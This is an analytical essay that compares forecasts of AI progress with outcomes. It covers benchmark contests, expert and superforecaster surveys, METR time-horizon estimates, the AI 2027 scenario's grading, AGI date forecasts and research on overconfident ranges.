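AI results have exceeded forecasters' 95th percentiles in at least three cases. Two were the best scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks in 2022. The third was an AI system reaching Olympiad gold in 2025, an outcome superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance. In most other cases, the result exceeded only the median forecast, and a few forecasts were too high. Several recent surveys collected no estimates above the 75th percentile, so we can't know whether their forecasters' upper bounds would have held.

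### Four benchmarks in 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group ran a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Forecasters predicted the best score that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. MATH and MMLU test language models, and MMLU's multiple-choice questions come from school, university and professional exams. The other two benchmarks test vision systems. In Something Something v2 a model identifies what is happening in a video, and in the adversarial version of CIFAR-10 it classifies images that researchers have altered to fool it.

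The best system in 2021 scored 6.9% on MATH. Forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the actual score was 67.5%. Both scores were above the forecasters' 90% intervals. The score on the video benchmark was 75.3%, slightly above the forecast of 73.0%, and the score on the altered-image benchmark was 66.6%, below the forecast of 70.4%. Both were within the 90% intervals.

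If four forecasts were independent and well calibrated, two or more outcomes would exceed their 95th percentiles about 1.4% of the time. But MATH and MMLU scores aren't independent, since both benchmarks test the same kind of model.

The contest may have made the intervals too narrow. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 for four years of questions and 60 to 70 participants, or about $20 per person per question. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution people could enter. Eli Lifland, a participant, later estimated a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen inside his 90% interval without this limit. For MATH, he was 90% sure the result would still have exceeded his 95th percentile.

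Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score using software without the limit. The June 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

Researchers published the 50.3% result on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. Benchmark records rise in jumps, so whether a forecast for a fixed date fails can depend on the week in which one paper comes out. If this paper had come out later, the forecasts for the next two years would still have been too low. The forecasters expected 21% in 2023 and 31% in 2024, and a panelist quoted by Murphy and colleagues put the actual scores at 72% and 90%.

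### Probabilities for results that happened

The XPT began in June 2022, so many of its participants could have known about the jump on MATH before they finished forecasting. They still expected slower progress than occurred. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, domain experts gave a probability of 21.4% to the result on MATH, 25% to the result on MMLU and 43.5% to the result on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long passages. Superforecasters gave 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%, respectively.

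These probabilities give each outcome's percentile in the forecasters' distributions. A forecaster who gives a 9.3% chance to a score at least as high as the actual one has placed that score at about their 91st percentile, above an upper bound set at their 90th percentile but below one set at their 95th. The MMLU result was at the superforecasters' 93rd percentile, the QuALITY result at their 80th, and the Olympiad gold medal at their 98th. If the 95th percentile is the upper bound, one of the four outcomes exceeded the superforecasters' bound. None exceeded the bound of the experts, who gave the medal an 8.6% chance.

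This conversion assumes that each probability covers every score at or above the outcome. If a probability covered only a narrow band of scores around the outcome, it would be small even for a result in the middle of the distribution, and the conversion would make the forecasters look worse than they were. The Olympiad figure doesn't have this problem because it is the chance of a gold medal by a certain date.

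The probability that a well-calibrated forecaster assigns to a result at least as high as the actual one should average 50% over many questions. Over these four, the experts averaged 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%. If the questions were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would average as low as the experts about 4% of the time, and as low as the superforecasters about once in a thousand times. The questions weren't independent, so both figures overstate the evidence that the forecasts were too low. Still, the experts seem to have forecast too low as well, even though the results stayed within their upper quantiles.

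Forecasters answered the Olympiad question with a year, so the upper bound on progress is the early end of their range. The medal came in July 2025, before the superforecasters' 5th percentile but after the experts', so the 5th percentile would have worked as an upper bound only for the experts. After the MATH result of 2022, the forecast on a similar Metaculus question moved from about ten years away to about seven, but the medal came after three.

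### A survey with good medians

The 421 respondents to the AI Digest survey underestimated AI revenue but were more accurate in forecasting the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025. Epoch AI found that their median forecast was nearly exact on two of the benchmarks. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems where a score of 1 matches the human experts' baseline, the median forecast was 1.1 and the actual best score was 1.13. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the actual best score was 40.7%.

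The median forecast was too low on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions (62% forecast, 82% actual), and on OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks (60% forecast, 72.6% actual). It was too high on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs (88% forecast, 80.9% actual).

None of these outcomes would have exceeded a typical respondent's upper bound. Even on Cybench, 70% of the respondents' 80% intervals contained the outcome, so at most 30% of the upper ends were too low. On OSWorld, 85.8% of the intervals contained the outcome. However, Epoch AI raised that outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after publication, and the 85.8% may be based on the lower figure.

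The Cybench score was 20 points above the median forecast but still inside most of the intervals. The earlier MMLU forecasters gave narrower ranges, so the 2022 MMLU score exceeded their 95th percentile even though it was only 10 points above their forecast.

An outdated baseline may explain about half of the Cybench error. The organisers told respondents that the best score so far was 35%, because they didn't know that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025). The median forecast was 27 points above the 35% baseline. Adding 27 points to the correct baseline gives 72%, half-way between the median forecast and the outcome. Some respondents also expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test, because such scores might attract scrutiny.

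The combined median forecast for FrontierMath, 40%, was almost exactly right, but this was because it fell between the forecasts of one group that guessed too low and another that guessed too high. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. People who answered before the announcement had a median of about 10%, which was roughly 30 points too low and which o3 had exceeded by the end of 2024. People who answered afterwards had a median about 10 points too high.

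If the early group's median forecast was about 10%, many of their 90th percentiles for the end of 2025 may have been below the score that o3 reached within weeks. The published interval data don't separate the early group's forecasts from the later group's, so this can't be checked.

The RE-Bench outcome comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks other leading models might have scored higher if someone had tested them. A few respondents forecast scores above 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores on the seven tasks. No score could exceed an upper bound that high, but setting one shows that the forecaster hadn't looked at the scale.

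### What the expert panel expected

LEAP's experts forecast FrontierMath scores in mid-2025, half a year after the AI Digest respondents, but were less accurate. The median expert expected 31% by the end of the year, and the actual score was 40.7%. Murphy and colleagues report that the experts' median 75th percentile was 41.3%, just above the actual score. That score exceeded both the public's median forecast of 27% and its 75th percentile of 35%.

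The two surveys probably differ partly because their respondents started from different scores. LEAP's experts saw a baseline of 19% from Epoch AI's own tests, while the AI Digest respondents who answered after o3 had OpenAI's internal figure of 24%. Epoch AI's highest score for o3 was 18.7%. The lower baseline was the right one for this question because the outcome also came from Epoch AI's tests, but it made the experts' forecasts less accurate.

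Their later forecasts look worse. The median forecast was 55% for the end of 2027 and 75% for 2030, and the upper quartiles were 70% and 93%. These forecasts cover FrontierMath's first three tiers but not Tier 4, which is harder. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 Tier 4 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* It has therefore very probably exceeded 70% on the easier tiers, more than a year before the end of 2027, and may have exceeded 93%. But 70% and 93% are only upper quartiles, the highest figures that LEAP collects.

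LEAP's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro failed faster. The benchmark uses problems from programming contests, and its developers keep adding new ones so that models can't have seen them in training. *LiveCodeBench Pro* reports that the best model without outside tools scored 0% on the hard problems when the benchmark was introduced. In late 2025, LEAP's median expert forecast a score of 14% on these problems for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Within weeks of the survey closing, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached the 33% forecast for 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

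However, a reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' 14% corresponds to about two, so they were off by three problems. A model that solves 14% of such problems in the long run would get five or more out of 15 about one time in twenty, and a lucky score is more likely here because the record is the best result among many models. The reader also noted that before GPT-5.2, the four leading models had solved one problem each and three different problems between them, so combining their results would have given 20%.

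Later problem sets may be harder, and future models may score below 33% on them. Lower scores would not make the forecast correct, because the question asks for the highest accuracy, which the Forecasting Research Institute says will be at least 33%.

### Matching human experts

For some benchmarks, forecasters predicted when AI would match a human group. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about a test of solving problems in virology laboratories. The median respondent thought that language models would not match a top team of virologists on it until after 2030. The researchers then tested such a team and found that o3 had matched it within months of the survey, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy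 of safeguards*.

The median forecast was off by five years or more. Respondents had to guess how well the human team would do, so the error may reflect misjudgment of the virologists as much as of the models. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that individual experts with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8% on the test. Anyone who expected the humans to score 60% or 70% would have thought the threshold was much further away than it was.

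The result is less certain for ForecastBench, which compares the predictions of AI systems with those that a group of superforecasters made in 2024. In a LEAP survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat this baseline by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. By July several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

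The panel forecast something slightly different from parity, and the leading system's confidence interval overlaps substantially with the superforecasters'. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) lists other objections from panelists, including that the AI systems and the humans answer different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty, and that new systems enter every two weeks, so one will eventually beat the baseline by luck. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objections are sound. It also noted that superforecasters were almost 50% more accurate than the best AI on questions from prediction markets. A few months later, an AI system ranked above them on those questions too.

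### Time horizons

METR, a research group that tests AI systems on long tasks, publishes the best-known series of time horizons. It first estimates how long a skilled person needs for each task. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it then fits a logistic curve to each model's results. The chance that the model completes a task of length t can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

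where h is the 50% time horizon and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting P to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h × 0.25^(1/β), which is always shorter than h.

In LEAP's eighth survey, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% horizon by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That exceeded the public's median and fell just short of the other two, with more than seven months left in the year. If the record then doubled only once a year, it would pass those two medians within about two months.

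The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile. An increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 implies a doubling about every seven months. But the median expert didn't expect an 80% horizon of 8 hours until 2030, and an increase from 3.4 to 8 hours between those dates implies a doubling time of roughly three years. The medians on the two questions may come from different people, and some experts may have expected a sharp slowdown. It seems more likely that many thought of 8 hours as a distant milestone and didn't work out how few doublings away it was.

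The published results contain no 90th or 95th percentile for these horizons. One substitute is *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* (2025), a play-money prediction market on the 50% horizon. The record in August 2025 was 2 hours and 17 minutes, set by GPT-5. At one point bettors gave an 11% chance that the record would be between 16 and 24 hours by the following August, and a 4% chance that it would be longer. METR estimated Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more. If the preview counts as a released model, the outcome was at about the market's 85th percentile or higher.

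METR's measurements can't show whether it exceeded the 95th percentile, which was a little under 24 hours. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable because its current set has too few tasks long enough to test such models. In early 2026, one forecaster gave a median of 24 hours for the end of the year and a 20th percentile of about 15 hours. The record passed the 20th percentile by May, but METR may be unable to tell whether it ever passes the median. The 80% horizon will remain measurable for longer because it is much shorter. For Mythos Preview, it is at most about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

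METR has also replaced its tasks, which changed the scale. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared METR's old and new measurements of the same seven systems. Each doubling on the old scale corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. An eightfold increase on the old scale would therefore be about twelvefold on the new one, so a forecaster's upper bound of tenfold would hold on the old scale but appear to fail on the new one. The estimate is rough because it uses only seven systems, and its 95% confidence interval runs from an 8.4-fold to an 18-fold increase in this example.

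### The forecasts together

The last column gives the highest figure the outcome is known to have exceeded. For the XPT and the play-money market, it instead gives the outcome's approximate position in the forecasters' distribution.

| Forecast | Test and date | Central forecast, or chance given to the outcome | Outcome | Exceeded, or position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, 2021 | MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | 95th percentile |
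| Steinhardt, 2021 | MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% | 95th percentile |
| Steinhardt, 2021 | Something Something v2, June 2022 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Central forecast |
| Steinhardt, 2021 | CIFAR-10 (altered images), June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% | None |
| XPT, 2022 | MATH | Chance: superforecasters 9.3%, experts 21.4% | Occurred | 91st and 79th percentiles |
| XPT, 2022 | MMLU | Chance: superforecasters 7.2%, experts 25% | Occurred | 93rd and 75th percentiles |
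| XPT, 2022 | QuALITY | Chance: superforecasters 20.1%, experts 43.5% | Occurred | 80th and 57th percentiles |
| XPT, 2022 | Olympiad gold by July 2025 | Chance: superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% | Occurred | 98th and 91st percentiles |
| AI Digest, 2024–25 | RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Median |
| AI Digest, 2024–25 | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Median |
| AI Digest, 2024–25 | Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Median |
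| AI Digest, 2024–25 | OSWorld, end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Median |
| AI Digest, 2024–25 | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | None |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 31% | 40.7% | Median |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (hard), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | Median |
| Biosecurity survey | Matching top virologists | After 2030 | Within months | Median |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Beating superforecasters on ForecastBench | 2030 | Parity by July 2026 | Not settled |
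| LEAP experts, 2026 | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May | None by May |
| Play-money market | 50% time horizon, August 2026 | Chance of 16 hours or more: 15% | At least 16 hours | 85th percentile or higher |

The outcomes are heavily one-sided, but many of the rows depend on the same few language models and five of the rows cover mathematics, so they amount to far fewer than 19 independent tests.

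### Ceilings, selection and training for the test

Benchmark scores can't exceed 100%, so an upper estimate for a nearly solved benchmark may hold simply because scores have little room to rise. A score can exceed a 75th percentile of 93% by at most seven points, and it is very unlikely to exceed a 95th percentile of 99%. Forecasts made while scores are still low, like those for MATH in 2021, are a much harder test of experts' upper estimates.

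Researchers also choose which benchmarks to build, and forecasters choose which to ask about. A test on which every model scores zero for ten years attracts little attention, and forecasting contests rarely include it. One LEAP panelist argued that many older benchmarks were just within reach of the models of their day, whereas FrontierMath's problems are near the limit of what humans can do. This selection makes it risky to infer from fast-rising scores that AI in general is improving as fast. It doesn't excuse the forecasters, who knew which test they were predicting and could have allowed for the selection. Nor was it obvious that models would soon do well on MATH, since at least one person told its creators that it was pointlessly far beyond what models could do.

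The same applies to training towards a test. Some staff at AI companies have the job of raising the score on SWE-bench Verified, and several respondents to the AI Digest survey gave this as a reason for their high forecasts. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath and has the problems and solutions for all but 50 of them. A score raised in these ways still counts against a forecast of the score, but it is much weaker evidence about a forecast of what AI can do in a mathematics department.

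Flaws in a benchmark can raise or lower scores. Epoch AI was puzzled that scores on SWE-bench Verified hadn't come closer to 90% by the end of 2025. It doubted that bad questions were the cause, since earlier estimates put the error rate at 5 to 10%. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. A model that solved every problem correctly but was marked wrong on those 82 would score about 84%, so the forecast of 88% may have been too high because of the faulty tests. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems during training, which would raise their scores.

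FrontierMath had a similar fault. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of all the benchmark's problems. The 40.7% score from 2025 and any score from late 2026 therefore come from different versions of the test, and the corrections may explain some of the rise between them.

Even with the same questions, the score depends on the software that connects the model to the test. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* gives 50.5% for GPT-5.4 with one program and 54.7% with another, while OpenAI had reported 57.7%. For the smallest version of the model, the same two programs gave 37.4% and 52.1%. That difference of about 15 points is larger than the miss on MMLU in 2022, though much smaller than the 38 points by which scores on MATH exceeded their forecast. A forecaster predicting the highest reported score therefore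 has to allow for the most favourable setup that anyone will find.

Few independent measurements exist to help separate progress from the quirks of a test. Of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's audit of public evidence on AI progress, 52 came from METR's time-horizon programme. These results share tasks and methods, so an error in how METR estimates task length could affect many of them at once. Costa found no open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) with a METR horizon among the 35 in the sample, so the series contains only one group's tests of closed models.

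## Do forecasts of AI milestones and real-world effects err in the same direction?

Forecasts of AI milestones and real-world effects have erred in both directions. Researchers' forecasts of when AI would master language and programming were too late, and those for games and robotics were too early. Forecasters also expected more public concern about AI than a yearly polling average has shown, and *AI 2027* described faster progress than occurred in 2025. Most of these errors are in medians or single best guesses, so they don't violate upper or lower bounds. Nobody can yet score forecasts of when AI will match people at nearly everything.

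### Thirty-two milestones

For AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, Katja Grace, John Salvatier and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers about 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. For each task, respondents estimated the number of years until there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that a leading laboratory could automate it within a year if it tried. The 10% estimate is in effect an upper bound on the speed of progress.

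Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, compared the experts' median answers with what AI could do by February 2023. He judged that AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones, while the experts' answers implied about 9. He also calculated their Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.19 at first, and 0.21 after Levermore changed his judgement on two milestones.

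If every date had been 1.5 times further away, the score would have worsened to 0.27, and if every date had been 1.5 times closer, to 0.29. Even a factor of 1.2 in either direction would have made it worse. The experts' dates were therefore about right on average, but the score is much weaker evidence that they knew which tasks would come first. Someone who gave all 32 tasks the same 28% chance, which also implies 9 successes, would have scored about 0.22. Levermore shuffled the experts' dates among the tasks and got 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that they could tell the fast areas from the slow ones. But he tried only one shuffle, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. The experts did know something about the order, but they were also too sure about several tasks, which worsened their score about as much as their knowledge improved it.

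Six tasks account for about 70% of the total penalty. AI had done all six by February 2023, although the experts' median date for each was 2026. They include writing simple Python code and transcribing speech as well as a person does. The experts also gave AI at least an even chance of doing four tasks that it hadn't done: folding laundry and three video game challenges. They got the total number of milestones right because their errors in language and code offset those in games and robotics.

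Levermore thought his method was unfair to the experts because he rounded each probability down to the nearest one they had stated. Reading the probabilities off a straight line between the stated years gives a score of about 0.22, so the rounding hardly matters. A more serious problem is that the survey asked what would be feasible, while Levermore could only check what laboratories had publicly done. Few companies have a reason to spend a year on Angry Birds, one of the video games in the survey. If AI could have done several tasks that nobody tried, the true count of feasible tasks is above 10 and the experts' forecasts were too slow overall. Levermore's 90% interval for the count ran from 7 to 15.

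AI achieved none of the tasks earlier than the experts' range. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander found only one task outside that range. The experts had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best Angry Birds players by 2022, and it had not. By early 2023, 28 of the tasks had passed the year by which the experts gave AI a 10% chance of success. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, AI would have achieved about three of those 28 before that year, but it achieved none that early.

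AI may since have reached the bound in mathematics. The 2016 panel gave AI a 10% chance of proving theorems worthy of the top journals by 2026 and a 50% chance by 2066. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of open problems by October 2026. If those proofs hold up, AI reached the milestone at about the 10% date, forty years before the median. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one, though mathematicians may need several years to confirm the claim.

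AI Impacts repeated the milestone survey in 2022, and the forecasts were much less accurate. Nine milestones came before the experts' median dates and none came after. Eight of the nine came so early that the experts had given them less than a 10% chance of happening by then, so they count as exceeding an upper bound. But some were not forecasting errors in the usual sense, because AI had already reached them before the survey. For example, a poker program beat leading professionals in 2019, but the 2022 panel expected this in 2027.

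Respondents may have assumed that a question about the future couldn't describe something that already existed, or they may have read the task more strictly than the judges did. Alexander answers the first objection by citing five tasks that ChatGPT accomplished three months after the survey. The experts' median dates for those tasks were four to ten years away.

Nearly all of the 2022 respondents were new, so the difference could be due to who answered. Alexander suspects instead that people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as ten for a moderately hard task, whatever the current date. The forecast date for the typical milestone moved three years later between the two surveys, half of the six years expected if people always chose the same number. If he is right, the 2016 forecasts did well partly by luck, because ten years happened to be a fair guess at the time.

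### Compute and publications against benchmarks

Open Philanthropy paid for a larger set of forecasts on Metaculus in 2019. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. For each question, he found the outcome's percentile in the forecasters' combined distribution. These percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100 if the forecasts are well calibrated, and should bunch near the top if progress is usually faster than expected.

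Together, the 69 percentiles were spread evenly enough for Prieto to find no bias. But with 69 questions, the test can detect a bias only if the share of outcomes below some percentile differs from the expected share by at least about 16 percentage points.

The even spread also hid differences between categories. Benchmark scores rose faster than forecasters expected, while computing power and the number of new papers rose more slowly. Economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, were slightly below the forecasts, but chance could explain the difference. When an outcome fell below the median forecast, it was more likely to be below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, it would have been four times as likely to be between the 10th and the 50th, so the lower bounds failed more often than they should have.

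The slow categories are weak evidence about AI itself. Some of the compute questions concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and Prieto notes that the number of papers in a six-month period may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also closed before or soon after ChatGPT's release. The result for benchmarks deserves more weight because forecasts in later surveys and tournaments mostly erred in the same direction.

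### How fast was AI 2027?

To grade *AI 2027*, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated how fast each quantity had moved relative to the scenario. OpenAI's valuation, for example, was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, leading companies reach $500 billion that June, but OpenAI reached it in October, so a rise that took two months in the scenario took six in reality.

The overall figure of about 65% depends on how one combines the predictions. Averaging all 15 individually gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category because seven of the 15 were about compute, which was mostly on pace, and they regard capabilities as a better guide to progress.

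When the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, graded it again in August 2026, the pace came out at 70–90%. AI had not necessarily sped up, because the group had removed old predictions from the calculation, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025. On one of those benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, the best score had risen by only a fifth as much as predicted.

In both gradings, the speed-up that AI gives to AI research was one of the slowest quantities, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of the initial speed-up. Then in November 2026, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this would put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. METR's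 estimate also surprised other forecasters. According to Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence from their report, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Progress on everyday work looks slower. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from figures published by OpenAI and Google that the tasks AI completes inside those companies are far shorter than *AI 2027* implied, and that the length of OpenAI's tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than in the scenario. Real tasks are messier than test tasks, so both findings could be correct. Whether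 *AI 2027* was too fast then depends on which tasks are measured, and the messy ones are probably more relevant to a forecast about automating research.

### Risk levels, public concern and politics

Respondents to the AI Digest survey of late 2024, who underestimated AI revenue by nearly half, also made forecasts about risk and public opinion. OpenAI rates the risk from its models in several areas as low, medium, high or critical. According to Epoch AI, the median respondent gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high by the end of 2025, which it did. Respondents gave 60% and 65% chances of increases from low to medium in cybersecurity and model autonomy, and both happened too.

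An event with a 30% chance is not very surprising when it happens, and no bound failed here. The Brier score for the three questions is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to each, but three questions are far too few to judge the respondents. Their reasons are more informative. Many doubted that AI could help experts invent truly new threats, and they seem to have been right. But a model could also reach the high level by giving meaningful help to people with basic training, and that happened sooner than respondents expected. The outcome also depended on a decision by OpenAI, and some respondents expected the company to avoid reporting higher risks.

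Respondents made the opposite error on public concern and overestimated it. They forecast the share of Americans who would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem at the end of 2025. The median forecast was 2%, up from about 0.45% in 2024, but the actual share was 0.625%. In a poll of 1,000 people, that is about six mentions rather than 20. Some of those who forecast more than 5% expected concern about jobs and AI safety to surge.

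The AI Futures Project says its biggest forecasting error was about AI's public salience, but wonders whether it chose the wrong measure, since AI seems much more prominent than a year earlier. The "most important problem" question can also miss concern about AI, because someone who fears losing a job to AI may well answer "unemployment". It is therefore safer to conclude that forecasters misjudged the results of this poll than that they misjudged how much people worry about AI.

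*AI 2027* also predicted political change too early. In its scenario, China's government merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026 and prioritizes acquiring compute for them, but the group found no sign of this when it checked in August. Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, which Todd considers correct.

### Dates for general AI

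Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) requires a single system to pass several tests, including the math section of an American college-entrance exam and the video game Montezuma's Revenge. According to The Decoder, the median forecast in July 2023 was January 2026, down from October 2042 about a year earlier. The question was still open after January 2026, so the median was too early.

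| Forecast made | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | January 2026 | April 2027 | June 2030 |
| June 2026 | November 2026 | June 2028 | March 2032 |
| October 2026 | September 2026 | September 2027 | November 2029 |

By late July 2026 the median had moved to August 2028, sixteen months later than in the previous August. Forecasters had become more optimistic about the pace of progress even though their median had moved later. A forecast of an arrival date has to move later while the event fails to happen, because the early dates drop out. If forecasters had only removed the dates that had passed from their August 2025 distribution, the median in July 2026 would have been about mid-2029, almost a year later than their actual forecast, assuming an even spread of probability between the quartiles.

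Over the next three months the median moved forward by almost a year, to September 2027 in the Metaculus listing of 26 October. The lower quartile in that listing was 23 September 2026, a date that had passed a month earlier. Some forecasts may have been out of date, or some forecasters may have believed that a system already met the criteria but that nobody had yet run all the tests.

Forecasts for stronger forms of AI are even harder to check. The median expert on the LEAP panel expects general AI in 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. These dates assume that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists, which the median expert thinks is 80% likely. The forecasts therefore imply a chance of general AI by 2039 that is nearer 20% than 25%. If it arrives in 2028, it will be earlier than the lower quartile, but the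 survey published no 5% date to compare it with. If progress is slow, nobody will be able to show before 2065 that the upper quartile was too early.

The wording of a question can affect forecasts more than any evidence about AI. In the 2016 survey, the researchers' median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061. When the survey asked when machines could take over every occupation, the median was 2138. Grace regarded the two as versions of the same question.

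Lifland and colleagues, who wrote *AI 2027*, now expect an AI that outperforms the best human researchers at AI research to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. In August, the most bullish of them had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. If governments or companies do slow development, a late arrival won't refute the new forecast. Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 has a clearer deadline. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* proposes counting it as false if, by the start of July 2027, AI plainly can't do things such as automate most remote office work.

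The Forecasting Research Institute found that XPT participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with known outcomes had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Accuracy so far therefore didn't help in choosing between their long-range forecasts. The finding isn't decisive, because luck affects any score based on 38 questions. If half of the variation in scores were due to luck, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.2. Many of the questions also concerned rare events that didn't occur or trends that continued. A participant could do well on those by expecting little to change, which is poor preparation for judging whether AI will have large effects.

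The XPT's next questions close in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence*, will affirm by then that general AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

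## Which errors of judgement make upper bounds too low?

People usually give ranges that are too narrow, so outcomes fall outside them more often than they should. That error alone would put about as many outcomes below the range as above it, but AI benchmark scores and revenue have mostly come out above. Forecasters also push the whole range down when they start from old data or assume that fast growth will soon slow, and there is clear evidence of both in AI forecasts. Some researchers also blame the caution of scientists who write consensus reports, but the evidence for that is weaker.

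### Narrow ranges

In the classic experiments of the 1960s, Alpert and Raiffa asked students, most of them at Harvard Business School, to estimate quantities such as the share of respondents who preferred bourbon to scotch (*A progress report on the training of probability assessors*). Each group received different instructions for choosing its lowest and highest values.

| Lowest and highest values requested | True values that should fall outside | True values that did |
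|---|---|---|
| 1st and 99th percentiles | 2% | 46% |
| 0.1st and 99.9th percentiles | 0.2% | 40% |
| Minimum and maximum possible | None | 47% |
| "Astonishingly" low and high | Very few | 38% |

Students told to name the highest possible value missed about as often as those allowed to leave a 1% chance of something higher. If experts behave the same way, readers can infer very little about how often outcomes will exceed a value from its being called the "highest plausible" one.

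The students' middle ranges were also too narrow. Half of the true values should have fallen between the 25th and 75th percentiles, but *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025) quotes Alpert and Raiffa's finding that twice as many fell outside as inside. If the errors follow a bell curve, the middle ranges needed to be about 1.6 times wider and the 98% ranges about three times wider, so the error was worst at the extremes, where upper bounds lie.

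Results from later studies varied widely. In 1974 Hession and McCarthy found that 47% of true values fell outside the 98% ranges given by 37 graduate students. They had urged the students to check that their middle ranges held half of the probability, and most of those who then changed a range narrowed it. In 1975 Selvidge found only 10% outside. People in her study did better when they gave the middle values before the extremes (8% outside) than when they gave the extremes first (16%).

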